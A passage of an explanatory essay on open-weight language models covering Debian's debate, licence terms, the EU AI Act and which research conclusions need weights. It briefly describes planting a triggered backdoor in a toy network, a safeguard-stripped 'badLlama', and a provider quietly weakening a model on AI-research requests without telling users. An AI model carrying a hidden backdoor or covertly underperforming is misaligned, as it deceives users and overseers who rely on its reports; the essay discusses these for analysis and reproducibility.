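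Hartman replied with the example of a spam filter. A good filter learns from real spam and private mail, and spammers have no interest in licensing their messages freely, so a volunteer could publish everything the law allowed and still not meet the standard. Hartman wrote that free software had required people to give up convenient products, but had never ruled out a whole type of program. A filter trained only on freely licensed messages would be possible, but he expected it to work much worse.

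The spam filter is a serious problem for a strict rule, but it doesn't support the case for most open-weight language models. Alibaba and Moonshot could at least describe their data in detail and publish the parts they have the right to share. Hartman's draft might well have excluded their models too, since it did not allow developers to keep a more useful form private. He later acknowledged that the wording also applied to developers who had the data but couldn't legally distribute it, and suggested dropping that sentence.

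Either choice could also complicate distribution. If main excluded models, maintainers might have to change programs to download weights on first use, and those programs would fail on machines without internet access. If main included models and their data, Debian's volunteer-run mirrors would have to carry far more. *Why you cannot “apt install” an LLM (yet)* (Pappacoda, 2025) compares the 40 GB dataset that OpenAI used for the original GPT-2 with Debian's largest package, which is 1 GB. TinyStories, a dataset of children's stories for training very small models, is about 2 GB, so a tiny free language model may be feasible.

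Zhou withdrew the proposal in May 2025, before a vote. In Zhou (2025), *withdrawing Proposal A*, he wrote that the community was not ready and that supporters of other views had too little time to prepare. He also wanted to scan the archive for packages the rule would affect. Hartman's alternative had not attracted enough seconds, and he withdrew it in Hartman (2025), *Withdrawing my option*, so that nobody would trigger a vote by accident.

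In his message, Zhou also made an argument about security. He planned to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a chosen input, in a toy network, then ask people who consider weights the preferred form to repair it by editing the numbers. The challenge is a little unfair, because those people would fine-tune the network rather than edit it by hand. But they could not tell from fine-tuning whether the backdoor was gone. With the original data and training program, they could look for the poisoned examples and train a clean version.

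In August 2026, Debian voted on whether contributors may use generative AI in their work for the project (*General Resolution*, 2026). The winning option, "Responsible Use of Generative AI", neither endorses nor prohibits such use, and beat its closest rival by 203 votes to 148. It leaves open whether AI output derives from copyrighted training material, a question Glaser had wanted to settle in 2025. It also keeps the existing rules on licensing and software freedom, so it doesn't decide whether weights without their training data can enter main.

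### What the licences allow

Most disputes about definitions concern missing data and code, but some developers also restrict what people may do with the files they do publish.

| Term | MIT (DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5) | Apache 2.0 (gpt-oss, Qwen3) | Llama 3.2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs separate permission | Nobody | Nobody | Companies with over 700 million monthly users | Hosting businesses with over $20 million in revenue over 12 months, for commercial use |
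| Forbidden uses | None listed | None listed | A list of banned uses | Only unlawful ones |
| Credit | Keep the copyright notice | Keep notices and mark changed files | Display "Built with Llama" | Display "Kimi K3" in the largest commercial products |
| Duty to supply training data | None | None | None | None |

Apache 2.0 gives users a licence to the contributors' relevant patents, which ends if the user files a lawsuit alleging that the work infringes a patent. The MIT licence doesn't mention patents. Both licences are OSI-approved, and each gives students and large companies the same rights.

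Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, compared Llama 3.2 with the Open Source Definition and found that it failed four clauses:

- **Clause 2, source code:** Meta withholds the training data, so outsiders can't retrain the model.
- **Clause 5, no discrimination against people or groups:** the 700-million-user limit excludes Meta's largest competitors unless Meta agrees.
- **Clause 6, no discrimination against fields of use:** the licence bans a list of purposes.
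- **Clause 10, technology neutrality:** the terms change when someone builds Llama into a product.

Meta could fix the problems with clauses 5, 6 and 10 by rewriting a few paragraphs of the Llama licence, but to satisfy clause 2 it would have to publish something it has kept private. The same is true of models with much more generous licences, such as DeepSeek-R1, which has an MIT licence but also fails clause 2 on this reading.

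Nobel and colleagues overstate their case when they write that Meta has not disclosed the architecture it used to train Llama. Meta's inference code shows how the layers fit together, which anyone running the weights needs to know. Their larger point doesn't depend on this claim. Apple could build its Darwin operating system from other people's source code, but no outside engineer could have turned Llama 2 into Llama 3 with the weights alone.

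Moonshot's terms have become stricter. Its Kimi K2, released in July 2025, came with a slightly modified MIT licence that required products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. Stefano Maffulli, then the OSI's executive director, raised the licence for discussion on the organisation's licence list in *A new kind of badgeware license?* (Maffulli, 2025). "Badgeware" is software whose licence makes users display the author's brand. AboutCode's database of software licences nevertheless classifies the K2 licence as "Permissive" in its entry *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*.

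The Kimi K3 License keeps the branding rule and adds one for companies that sell access to the model. Moonshot AI defines "Model as a Service" as giving others enough access to control the inputs, parameters or training data, for example through an API. A company in that business needs a separate agreement before any commercial use of K3 if it and its affiliates have total revenue from all sources of more than $20 million over 12 consecutive months. A large cloud company would therefore exceed the limit even if it earned almost nothing from K3. The rule does not apply to internal use or to products that only use the model inside a particular feature.

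By the reasoning Nobel and colleagues applied to Llama, the K3 rule fails clause 5, because it depends on a company's size, and clause 6, because it singles out one line of business. The branding requirement is less clear-cut, since the OSI has approved at least one licence that requires on-screen credit. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, notes that Moonshot consistently calls K3 "open weight" and never describes the licence as open source.

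### The exemption in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives "free and open-source" a legal meaning of its own. Article 53 requires anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the European market to do the following:

- keep technical documentation for regulators
- give documentation to companies that build the model into their own systems
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training

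Providers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare either set of documentation. Those based outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there either. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary. According to the Act's recitals, the summary is still required because an open release doesn't necessarily reveal much about the training data.

To qualify as free and open-source under the EU AI Act, a model must have a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it. The provider must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and how to use it, but doesn't have to publish the training data or training code. GLM-5 could therefore qualify while failing the OSI's definition, Debian's Proposal A and the Free Software Foundation's standard.

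The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 say that a model is disqualified by licence terms that include restricting use to research or non-commercial purposes, banning redistribution, imposing restrictions above a certain number of users, and requiring a separate commercial licence for particular uses. A licence may require credit, or require people who share modified versions to use the same terms. It may also contain narrow, proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger public safety or fundamental rights. Under these guidelines, Llama's 700-million-user limit disqualifies it, and K3's rule for hosting companies very probably does too. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding one.

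A provider also loses the exemption by selling access to the model, even if only businesses pay and academics use it for free. Selling optional services doesn't end the exemption if people can use the model fully without them.

The exemption lapses altogether for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Their providers must prepare all the documentation, and must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect it against theft and tampering. A common estimate of training compute is:

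operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

For Olmo 3, which has 32 billion parameters and was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, this gives about 1.1 × 10²⁴, or a ninth of the threshold. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token and would pass the threshold at about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot trained the smaller K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, so K3 has very probably passed the threshold. If so, Moonshot would not gain an exemption by switching K3 to the MIT licence.

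People who fine-tune a model rarely take on these duties. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The extra reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1 Think used about 8% of the original GPU-hours, and most academic fine-tuning uses far less.

### What depends on the label

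The classification of open weights determines whether a program that depends on a trained model works as soon as Debian users install it or has to fetch the weights from elsewhere. It also determines whether a small European developer has to write technical documentation. A developer below the systemic-risk threshold can avoid that work by choosing a permissive licence and not charging for the model.

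The actual terms matter to hosting companies. On the day Moonshot published K3's weights, Willison counted seven providers offering the model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different hosts. The new rule evidently hadn't kept hosts away, though most of them charged the same price as Moonshot. Separate agreements also create legal risks for Moonshot. According to Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope*, contracts with American companies bring Moonshot within reach of US courts, and sanctions could forbid those contracts.

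Researchers can run and fine-tune a model on their own machines under any of the four licences in the table, although Meta withholds the licence for Llama 3.2's image-reading models from people and companies based in the EU. The AI Act also does not cover models developed solely for scientific research. The licence terms begin to matter when researchers publish a modified model. Nobel and colleagues think "badLlama", a version of Llama with its safeguards stripped out, plausibly violates Meta's licence. GLM-5 and DeepSeek-R1 use the MIT licence, which has no comparable restriction, so a group that wants to release such a model for study has a practical reason to start from one of them.

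## Which scientific conclusions require access to weights

Many researchers study closed models because paying for an API is much easier than running Kimi K3 on 32 H100s. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett et al., 2026) examines which conclusions those studies can support, focusing on claims that should still hold when someone else tests the same model later.

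Anyone who draws a scientific conclusion from a language model's output assumes that the model will stay the same, that the behaviour comes from the model and not from software around it, and that the output contains enough information to answer the question. With a closed model, any of these assumptions can fail. Michaelov and colleagues call these failures the versioning, credit assignment and information restriction problems.

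### Versioning

An alias, such as `gpt-5-chat-latest`, points to whichever version of a model the provider currently chooses. A dated snapshot, such as `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, is supposed to stay fixed until the provider retires it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that DeepSeek had used the alias `deepseek-chat` for ten documented releases in nineteen months.

A result obtained through an alias can stop holding within weeks, because the company can change the model behind the name. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had one model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas and graded a chatbot's replies over 20 turns. They counted flattery and support for the delusion as negative behaviour, and pushback or suggestions of outside help as positive. In an earlier test, in August 2025, `gpt-5-chat-latest` showed about ten times as much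 negative behaviour as positive. By October, the model OpenAI served under that name roughly reversed the ratio on the same 14 opening prompts. The sample was small, but ChatGPT-4o's results barely changed between the two tests, so a change in the testing procedure probably doesn't explain the reversal.

The best-known evidence of this kind, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), is older and more disputed. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The June version of GPT-4 did much worse at saying whether a number was prime, and some headlines said ChatGPT was getting dumber. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that all 500 test numbers were prime. When they tested 500 composite numbers, they found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always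 guessed "composite". They concluded that the model's behaviour had changed, but that there was no evidence it had lost capability.

Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to their own test. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, which seems to show that the March version had some real skill. But Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with factors below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about 82% of which are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. A model could score about 91% on the revised test by checking only for those three factors and otherwise answering "prime".

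The coding results are also easy to misread as a decline in ability. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran as submitted fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks. With the marks removed, 70% of its answers passed the tests, up from 52% for the earlier version. Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very hard to say whether the models were getting better or worse in general.

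The versioning problem depends on whether a result from March still held in June, not on whether GPT-4 got worse. The clearest evidence comes from an opinion survey in which 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between the two versions. When asked the same question twice, the March version changed its answer only 2.8% of the time and the June version 7.0%. Few later studies account for noise this carefully. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews several and finds that none reports the smallest change its method could detect.

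OpenAI offered the March and June versions as separate snapshots, so researchers could have avoided the drift for a while by specifying one of them. Evidence that snapshots themselves change is weaker. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used a GPT-4o snapshot to evaluate AI agents, and measured how strongly its judgements shaped the agents' preferences. The effect appeared in all eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight in June. The paper infers that the snapshot was silently updated, but a fault in the test software could also produce eight exact zeros.

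Model retirement is a more certain problem, because nobody can rerun an experiment on a model its provider has switched off. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, tried to repeat 18 software-engineering studies that used OpenAI models and had published their code and data. They could run only five, and could not fully reproduce the results of any. One of the five had reported that GPT-4 translated Python programs into other languages correctly 79.9% of the time, but the repeat runs gave about 46% to 55%. The original paper hadn't said which version of GPT-4 it used, so nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from a difference in models.

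Retired models affected five of the 18 studies, but missing files and unspecified software versions affected six each. Of the 85 papers that Angermeir and colleagues first considered, 35 had published no code or data. Open weights would not have fixed the missing files, the unspecified versions, or the unpublished code and data.

A provider could solve the versioning problem by letting researchers choose an exact version, keeping it available for years and giving them a way to check that it hasn't changed. None of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined lets an outsider verify that the model it serves is the one described in its safety evaluations. Outsiders can do some monitoring themselves. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a model the single letter "x" and record the log probabilities of its most likely first tokens,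 meaning the logarithms of the chances it gives them. They repeat this many times in two periods and calculate:

S = (1/*n*) × Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

Here *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are token *i*'s average log probabilities in the two periods, and *n* is the number of tokens. Because the values fluctuate even when nothing has changed, the test shuffles the measurements between the periods to see how often chance alone gives an S this large. The method can detect a single step of fine-tuning, and checking a model every hour costs about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. But it can't distinguish new weights from new hardware, and only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter return log probabilities.

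A researcher can keep a copy of an open-weight model's files so that the model does not change, although small differences between chips and software can still affect its answers.

### Credit assignment

A closed model's reply may depend on more than its weights. The provider can add a system prompt (instructions placed before the user's message), a web search, a calculator, or filters on inputs and outputs. It also chooses the rule for picking each token from the model's probabilities. Researchers who see only the reply can't tell which of these affected it.

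*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports how fine-tuning on ordinary instruction-following data changed the harmfulness of answers from two open models and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The open models became more harmful, while GPT-4o-mini became less harmful. The researchers found a reference to a safety evaluation in OpenAI's logs and suspected that the company had built protections into its fine-tuning service, so they concluded that they could say little about what fine-tuning itself had done. Someone who had tested only GPT-4o-mini might have concluded that this kind of fine-tuning makes models safer.

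The same model can behave differently through a company's API than on its website. In tests by Kirgis and colleagues, ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour through the API as on the ChatGPT website, and it suggested outside help 40 times as often on the website. OpenAI describes the API version as a way to evaluate the model people use on the website. For ChatGPT-5, the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction, so researchers can't correct API results with a fixed adjustment.

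Some providers now pass certain requests to a different model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, when a classifier (a smaller AI system that looks for risky requests) flags a biology question to Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 answers instead. A scientist comparing Fable 5 with Kimi K3 on biology questions could therefore score Fable 5 partly on the answers of Opus 5, which has less biology knowledge. The classifiers can also change while the model's name stays the same. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that a new classifier flags harmless coding requests more often than before.

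Users can see these substitutions, and Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* describes how the API labels them. A researcher can therefore exclude the affected answers but can't find out what Fable 5 would have written. The missing answers will be concentrated in the most sensitive topics. Willison reported that Anthropic initially limited Fable 5's effectiveness on requests about developing frontier language models without telling users, then apologised and made the intervention visible. Anyone who measured Fable 5's skill at AI research before that change may have tested a deliberately weakened model.

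A provider could offer the language model without the extra components, as OpenAI did with the original GPT-3, or let researchers switch them off. Researchers who have the weights can choose the system prompt and the rule for picking tokens themselves, and run the model without any hidden filter.

### Information restriction

A language model gives a probability to every next token, but a user normally sees only the token the system picks. Many experiments need the other probabilities. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a camper who forgets her pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead. To test whether a model's predictions fit basic physics, a researcher can check whether it gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water". Neither word has to be the model's first choice, so its output may contain neither.

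Linguists test grammar in the same way, by comparing the probabilities of two sentences that differ in one detail. The log probability of a sentence is the sum over its tokens:

log P(sentence) = Σ log P(token | all earlier tokens)

If a model returns only text, the researcher has to ask it which sentence is grammatical, which also tests whether the model understands a question about language. Larger and more heavily fine-tuned models tend to answer such questions better, and many closed models are both. A study that used questions for every model could therefore overestimate the closed models' grasp of grammar relative to that of smaller open models.

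Asking a model how confident it is doesn't solve the problem either. If a doctor asks for the probability of a diagnosis, the number the model writes may not match the probabilities inside the model.

Providers also withhold basic facts about their models. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) studied how persuasiveness increases with a model's scale, but had to use Epoch AI's estimates of scale for GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. Errors in those estimates would make the measured trend inaccurate.

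Without publishing a model's weights, a provider could return the probability of any token a researcher names, or run the researcher's analysis on its own servers. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model that has offered these probabilities since GPT-3 and AI21's Jurassic-1, which are no longer available. They know of none that provides its internal states. With the weights, researchers can get every token probability and internal state. But the weights don't show what was in the training data, so researchers can't use them to settle whether it included the test questions.

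### Verdicts by type of conclusion

Michaelov and colleagues judge each type of conclusion in light of all three problems. "Interpretability" here means explaining why a model behaves as it does, using either its behaviour or, in mechanistic work, its internal computations.

| Conclusion | Is a closed model enough? | Are open weights enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Existence proof: some system can do this | Yes | Yes |
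| A solution that others can check, such as a mathematical proof | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation: how a model behaves | Only if versioning is solved | Yes |
| Comparison of models | Only if versioning and credit assignment are solved | Yes |
| Interpretability from behaviour | Only if all three problems are solved | Yes |
| Mechanistic interpretability | No | Sometimes; may also need data or training code |

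The conclusions in the top two rows don't require access to weights because their validity doesn't depend on the model. A correct proof, for example, stays correct after the model that wrote it has been retired. Closed models could in principle support the conclusions in the next three rows, but Michaelov and colleagues know of no provider that offers the necessary versions and assurances, so they consider closed models unsuitable in practice for most of this work.

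Some of the verdicts are too simple. The evaluation row makes sense for a whole product, such as ChatGPT with its filters. For claims about the language model inside it, credit assignment matters too, as the paper acknowledges elsewhere. The "Yes" for interpretability from behaviour overstates what open weights allow, because the paper's definition includes attributing a behaviour to training data, which requires a fully open model such as Olmo 3.

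### Where the argument goes too far

I think Michaelov and colleagues overstate the case against studying closed models. In reply to the objection that open models are harder to use, they say that if no inference from a closed model is reliable, it isn't clear what anyone learns from studying one. But a dated result from a closed model can still be useful, just as a dated opinion poll is useful even though it describes voters in one particular week. Closed models also don't always change much. Chen and colleagues cite ChatLog, an earlier project that tracked ChatGPT on common benchmarks and found mostly shifts of under 5%. If a large effect appears every time a researcher repeats an experiment over several months and on several companies' models, it is unlikely to come from one update.

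The paper is also too optimistic about hosted copies of open models. It suggests them for researchers who lack the hardware and states that they resolve the versioning problem. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 API endpoints every hour for more than four months, and many of the changes they detected were at companies that host open-weight models. The 14 endpoints they followed at Fireworks each changed at an average rate of about 2.2 times a year. Hosts may also quantize a model, which can alter its answers. Of the seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI discloses the precision it uses for each model. It lists a 4-bit format for gpt-oss-120b, which Groq also serves, but at an undisclosed precision.

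This matters most for the largest models. A researcher who uses K3 through a host has much the same versioning problem as one who uses Claude, but the K3 researcher can later download the weights and check the important results. Hosts could also make checking easier. Replicate, for example, gives each deployment a hash, a short code calculated from its contents, and keeps old versions available, so a researcher can confirm that the files are identical.

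### Whether findings transfer to closed models

A researcher who studied only open-weight models would miss the most capable systems, since open models were roughly four to eight months behind in the first half of 2026. That delay is serious for safety work. Showing even once that a closed model can do something dangerous is immediately useful and, by the table's standard, doesn't require weights. If outside researchers waited for an open model to catch up, only the companies' staff and the testers they chose would study the danger in the meantime.

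Researchers who studied only open-weight models would also miss the systems that most people use. Kirgis and colleagues wanted to know how chatbots affect people with delusional ideas. An open-weight model with no system prompt or filters would have been easier to study, but they would have learned little from it about what users of ChatGPT experience. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to OpenAI's chief executive. Michaelov and colleagues accept this limitation and recommend studying deployed products when the question is about their effects on people.

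For other questions, researchers often hope that findings from open models also hold for closed ones. Michaelov and colleagues don't measure how often they do. The evidence on safety behaviour is discouraging. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models as controllers for a robot that assists patients. The median rate of safety violations was 72.8% for the 46 open-weight models and 23.7% for the 26 closed ones. Testing only the open models would have led researchers to greatly overestimate how often a typical closed model fails. Publishing the weights didn't necessarily cause this gap, because the models also differed in size and age. GPT-3.5, an old closed model, had a violation rate of 93.3%.

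The GPT-4o-mini experiment is a worse case because even the direction of the effect was different. Both results concern safeguards, which each company designs for itself and can place outside the model. Findings about features that open and closed models share, such as the basic network design and training on next-token prediction, seem more likely to transfer. But outsiders can't confirm how much is shared, because companies keep the details of closed models secret.

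Researchers who lack access to a closed model's weights can partly compensate by studying open models. They can find a mechanism in an open model, work out what behaviour it should cause, and test for that behaviour in several closed models. If the behaviour doesn't appear, the mechanism may be specific to the open model, or a filter may be hiding the behaviour in the closed ones. If it does appear, the closed models might share the mechanism, but a different one could produce the same text, and only someone with access to their internal states could check.

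## What published papers have done with open weights

For *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) read several hundred papers to find out what researchers do with open weights. Few had checked this before, although people often say that open-weight models are good for research. All three work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which studies technology policy.

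### How the CSET team chose its papers

The team started with eight families of open-weight models: GPT-2, Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, Falcon, Phi-3, Qwen and Qwen 1.5. A family normally had to be among the 100 most downloaded on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and appear at least four times on the site's leaderboard. Each Qwen family missed one requirement, but the team included both to get more Chinese models.

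For each model family, the team searched a database of over 260 million scholarly articles for papers with the family's name in the title or abstract, and took up to 100 of the most cited. This gave 557 papers, 516 of them distinct. The team dropped papers that only mentioned a model, and papers that only prompted one (sent it text and read the reply), since researchers can prompt a closed model too. That left 258 papers from 2019 to 2024, 242 of them distinct, that required the weights. These included 66 of the 100 Mistral papers but only 12 Falcon papers.

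Fine-tuning was the hardest case to judge, because OpenAI sells a service that fine-tunes its closed models. A fine-tuning paper counted if its authors used a technique that the service didn't offer, or more training data than it accepted. Some papers didn't state how much data they used, so the team couldn't always tell whether a paper counted.

### Seven uses of the weights

In about 67% of the 258 papers, researchers fine-tuned a model, usually on new data. Researchers at Ohio State University, for example, built a chemistry dataset and fine-tuned several open models on it. One of these models beat GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on many chemistry tasks. Other groups invented new ways to fine-tune. In 2021, Stanford researchers used GPT-2 to demonstrate prefix-tuning, which adapts a model to a task without updating most of its weights. Their paper has more than 4,000 citations.

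Researchers examined a model's internals in 27% of the papers. One group reverse-engineered the feed-forward layers, which are among the main components of a language model, to work out how they contribute to next-token prediction. Another tracked how the weights changed during training to find out which training examples influenced the model's behaviour.

Another 27% compressed a model so it would run on less hardware. Nvidia researchers cut a Mistral model from 12 billion parameters to 8 billion and a Llama 3.1 model from 8 billion to 4 billion. They removed parts of each network, then trained what remained to imitate a larger model. They reported that the compressed Mistral model beat every model of similar size on common benchmarks, and published its weights.

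The team classed 16% of the papers as "modification", which covers changes that fit no other category. Researchers at Meta, for example, altered the part of Llama 2 that keeps track of word order so that the model could handle longer documents. The team also included FlashAttention, a 2022 method that reduced the memory GPT-2 needs for long texts. At least seven other papers in the sample used it. FlashAttention's inventors tested it by training GPT-2 from scratch, so they needed OpenAI's published design but not the model's weights. A few of the 258 papers may therefore not belong in the count.

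Continued pretraining (8%) means training a model further on a large and varied body of text, usually updating all or most of its weights. One group trained Llama 2 on a collection of medical articles, abstracts and guidelines. No fixed amount of data separates continued pretraining from fine-tuning, so the team classifying the papers mostly followed each paper's wording.

Another 8% of the papers combined models. Researchers at Cairo University connected a language model to an image-recognition model trained on chest X-rays, and the combined system drafted reports for radiologists. Others merged the weights of a general-purpose model with those of a biology model.

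Only three papers, or 1%, tested hardware. In one, researchers compressed a version of Llama 3 that could process images, then ran it on a MacBook Pro and a Xiaomi phone.

Many papers did several of these things, which is why the shares add up to more than 100%.

### How researchers used closed models

For comparison, Miller and colleagues repeated the search for GPT-4 and Claude 3 and found 129 papers that used them. All 129 involved prompting, and none involved fine-tuning. The team knew that some companies offered fine-tuning, so it looked for examples and found eight more papers, all using OpenAI's GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which brought the comparison set to 137.

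Researchers can do a lot with prompts alone. One group compared 26 open and closed models on programming problems, and another had GPT-4 produce more than a million ratings and comments for training other models. Limited fine-tuning can be enough too. "The Reversal Curse" fine-tuned GPT-3 on only 3,600 examples, well within OpenAI's limit, and found that a model trained on invented statements of the form "A is B" failed to learn "B is A".

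The absence of fine-tuning among the 129 papers is weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI did not generally offer fine-tuning for its GPT-4 models until mid-2024, too late for most of the authors. Compressing or merging a model requires its weights, so the team could not have found those uses in any sample of closed-model papers. The team also removed prompting from the open-model sample but kept it in the closed one, which makes the two groups look more different than they are.

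Whether a use needs open weights can also change when companies change their services. While the team was working, OpenAI cut the maximum upload for fine-tuning from 1 GB to 512 MB. It also began to offer direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The team had already counted that technique as needing weights, and kept that classification because the new service was not available when the papers were written.

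### Who wrote the papers

Universities and other educational institutions contributed to 87% of the open-model papers and companies to 50%. About 35% had authors from both. Around 65% had an author at an American organisation, 38% had one at a Chinese organisation, and 12% had both. Britain and Canada followed with 6% each.

Miller and colleagues suggest that universities benefit from open models because they have skilled researchers but can't afford to train large models themselves. That is plausible, but the 87% doesn't show it. As the team points out, academics publish more than companies do. The team also gives no similar breakdown for the closed-model papers, and universities might have written most of those too.

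### What the shares leave out

The percentages cover only the 258 papers that the team judged to need weights, so the two-thirds figure for fine-tuning doesn't apply to all research with open models. Many of the other 299 papers named a model without using it, so 258 out of 557 isn't the share of research that needs weights.

The sample may contain too much fine-tuning, because a search of titles and abstracts misses papers that use a model without naming it there. The report's appendix on limitations acknowledges this gap but states that there is no reason to think the missing papers use models differently. There is a fairly good reason to think they do. A group that adapts Llama 2 for medicine will probably name it in the abstract, while a psychologist who runs one experiment on a dozen models probably won't list them.

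Ranking papers by citations favours work that is free to read, and authors can raise the count by citing themselves. The study chose model families by popularity and benchmark scores, which excluded models that researchers value for other reasons, such as OLMo, whose training data and checkpoints are public. None of the eight families has public training data, so the study can't show what researchers do with such data. The two Qwen families account for only 17 of the 258 papers, and the study included no model released after April 2024. Hugging Face has since retired the leaderboard, so nobody can repeat the selection exactly with newer models.

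These problems matter much less for the study's main finding, that researchers use open weights in at least seven ways and that other researchers often cite the results. A selective sample is enough to show this, but not to show how common each use is.

### Which models recent papers use

*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) covers far more papers in much less detail. Dunivin searched the full text of 21 million articles for the names of language models. The word "solar" rarely refers to the SOLAR language model, and many papers mention GPT-4 without using it, so Dunivin trained classifiers to remove such matches, along with disclosures that ChatGPT helped with the writing. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 that used a language model in the research itself.

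The classifier that separates use from mere mention matched another AI model's labels 89% of the time. Dunivin had checked those labels against 150 hand-coded passages. The classifier will have misread many individual papers, but errors of that size could hardly produce the large shifts below.

Papers that use a single family give the best evidence of what researchers choose, because papers that compare several families tend to include every prominent one. These are the shares for the first half of 2026:

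| Model family | Papers using one family | Papers using several |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (closed) | 44.2% | 64.6% |
| Qwen | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| Gemini (closed) | 6.2% | 32.9% |
| Claude (closed) | 4.0% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| Gemma | 1.9% | 14.6% |
| Mistral | 0.8% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss | 0.7% | 6.4% |
| Kimi | 0.1% | 4.8% |
| Any open-weight family | 44.0% | 87.2% |

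Across both columns, about 72% of the papers used at least one open-weight family. GPT's share of single-family papers was 80.9% in 2023. Llama's share peaked at 12.0% in 2025 and then fell, while Qwen's kept rising. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which measures the adoption of open models more broadly, also describes Qwen's lead as growing and Llama as stagnating. Only 19 single-family papers used Kimi, but papers appear months after the experiments they describe. Moonshot AI also published Kimi K3's weights after Dunivin's data ended.

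### How far research relies on Chinese models

Chinese developers made about 61% of the open-weight models that researchers chose for single-family papers in 2026, and most of those were Qwen. The figure depends heavily on where the researchers work. After adjusting for publication date and field, Dunivin estimates the following shares of single-family papers in 2026:

| Authors | Chinese open-weight model | Other open-weight model |
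|---|---|---|
| At a Chinese institution | 37.1% | 15.0% |
| No observed link to China | 9.2% | 18.5% |

Researchers with no observed link to China who chose an open-weight model still picked a non-Chinese one twice as often as a Chinese one. But their use of Chinese open-weight models has grown very quickly, from only 0.3% in 2023. These estimates are less certain than the overall shares, because Dunivin could identify the authors' country for only 39.5% of the single-family Qwen papers from 2026.

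Researchers in China and the United States use each other's models. WIRED examined more than 5,000 papers from NeurIPS, a large AI conference. According to The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026), WIRED found that Llama played a key part in more than 100 papers from Chinese institutions, and Qwen in more than 60 by American authors.

Dunivin concludes that valuing openness is not why scientists are turning to open models, arguing that if it were, researchers at Chinese institutions would also use more of the non-Chinese open models, and they don't. This doesn't quite follow, because a researcher in Beijing who wants weights for reproducibility and works on Chinese text has good reason to pick Qwen over Llama. Price and access could also produce the same pattern, since OpenAI does not offer its API in China. Dunivin accepts that the data can't separate these motives.

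### Whether closed models are gaining ground

An earlier count seems to show the opposite trend. In *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked at how papers cite 1,629 foundation models, meaning large pretrained models of every kind, including those for images and biology. They classified each citation as background, use of the model, or customisation, which mostly means fine-tuning. From 2020 through 2023, use of closed models grew by 423% a year and use of open ones by 24%.

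Those growth rates mostly reflect how little scientists used closed models in 2020. At 423% a year, use grows about 140-fold in three years, which is possible only from a tiny base. The two counts also barely overlap in time. Dunivin's data begin in 2023, with GPT in four-fifths of single-family papers, about what a surge in closed models up to that year would produce. Taken together, closed language models seem to have spread quickly through research until 2023, and open-weight ones seem to have regained some of their share since then. The number of papers using closed models may still be growing, because the total number of papers that use language models has grown so much.

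The two counts also differ widely in how much use of open models they find. Trišović and colleagues found that 78% of the models scientists had adopted since 2019 were open, while in Dunivin's figures for 2026, 44.0% of single-family papers used open models. Most of the difference probably comes from image models, which made up 62% of the use that Trišović and colleagues recorded. Many of these are small and old. Even in 2024, nearly three-quarters of the models that scientists adopted had fewer than a billion parameters. The 78% figure is therefore weak evidence about whether scientists need the weights of large language models.

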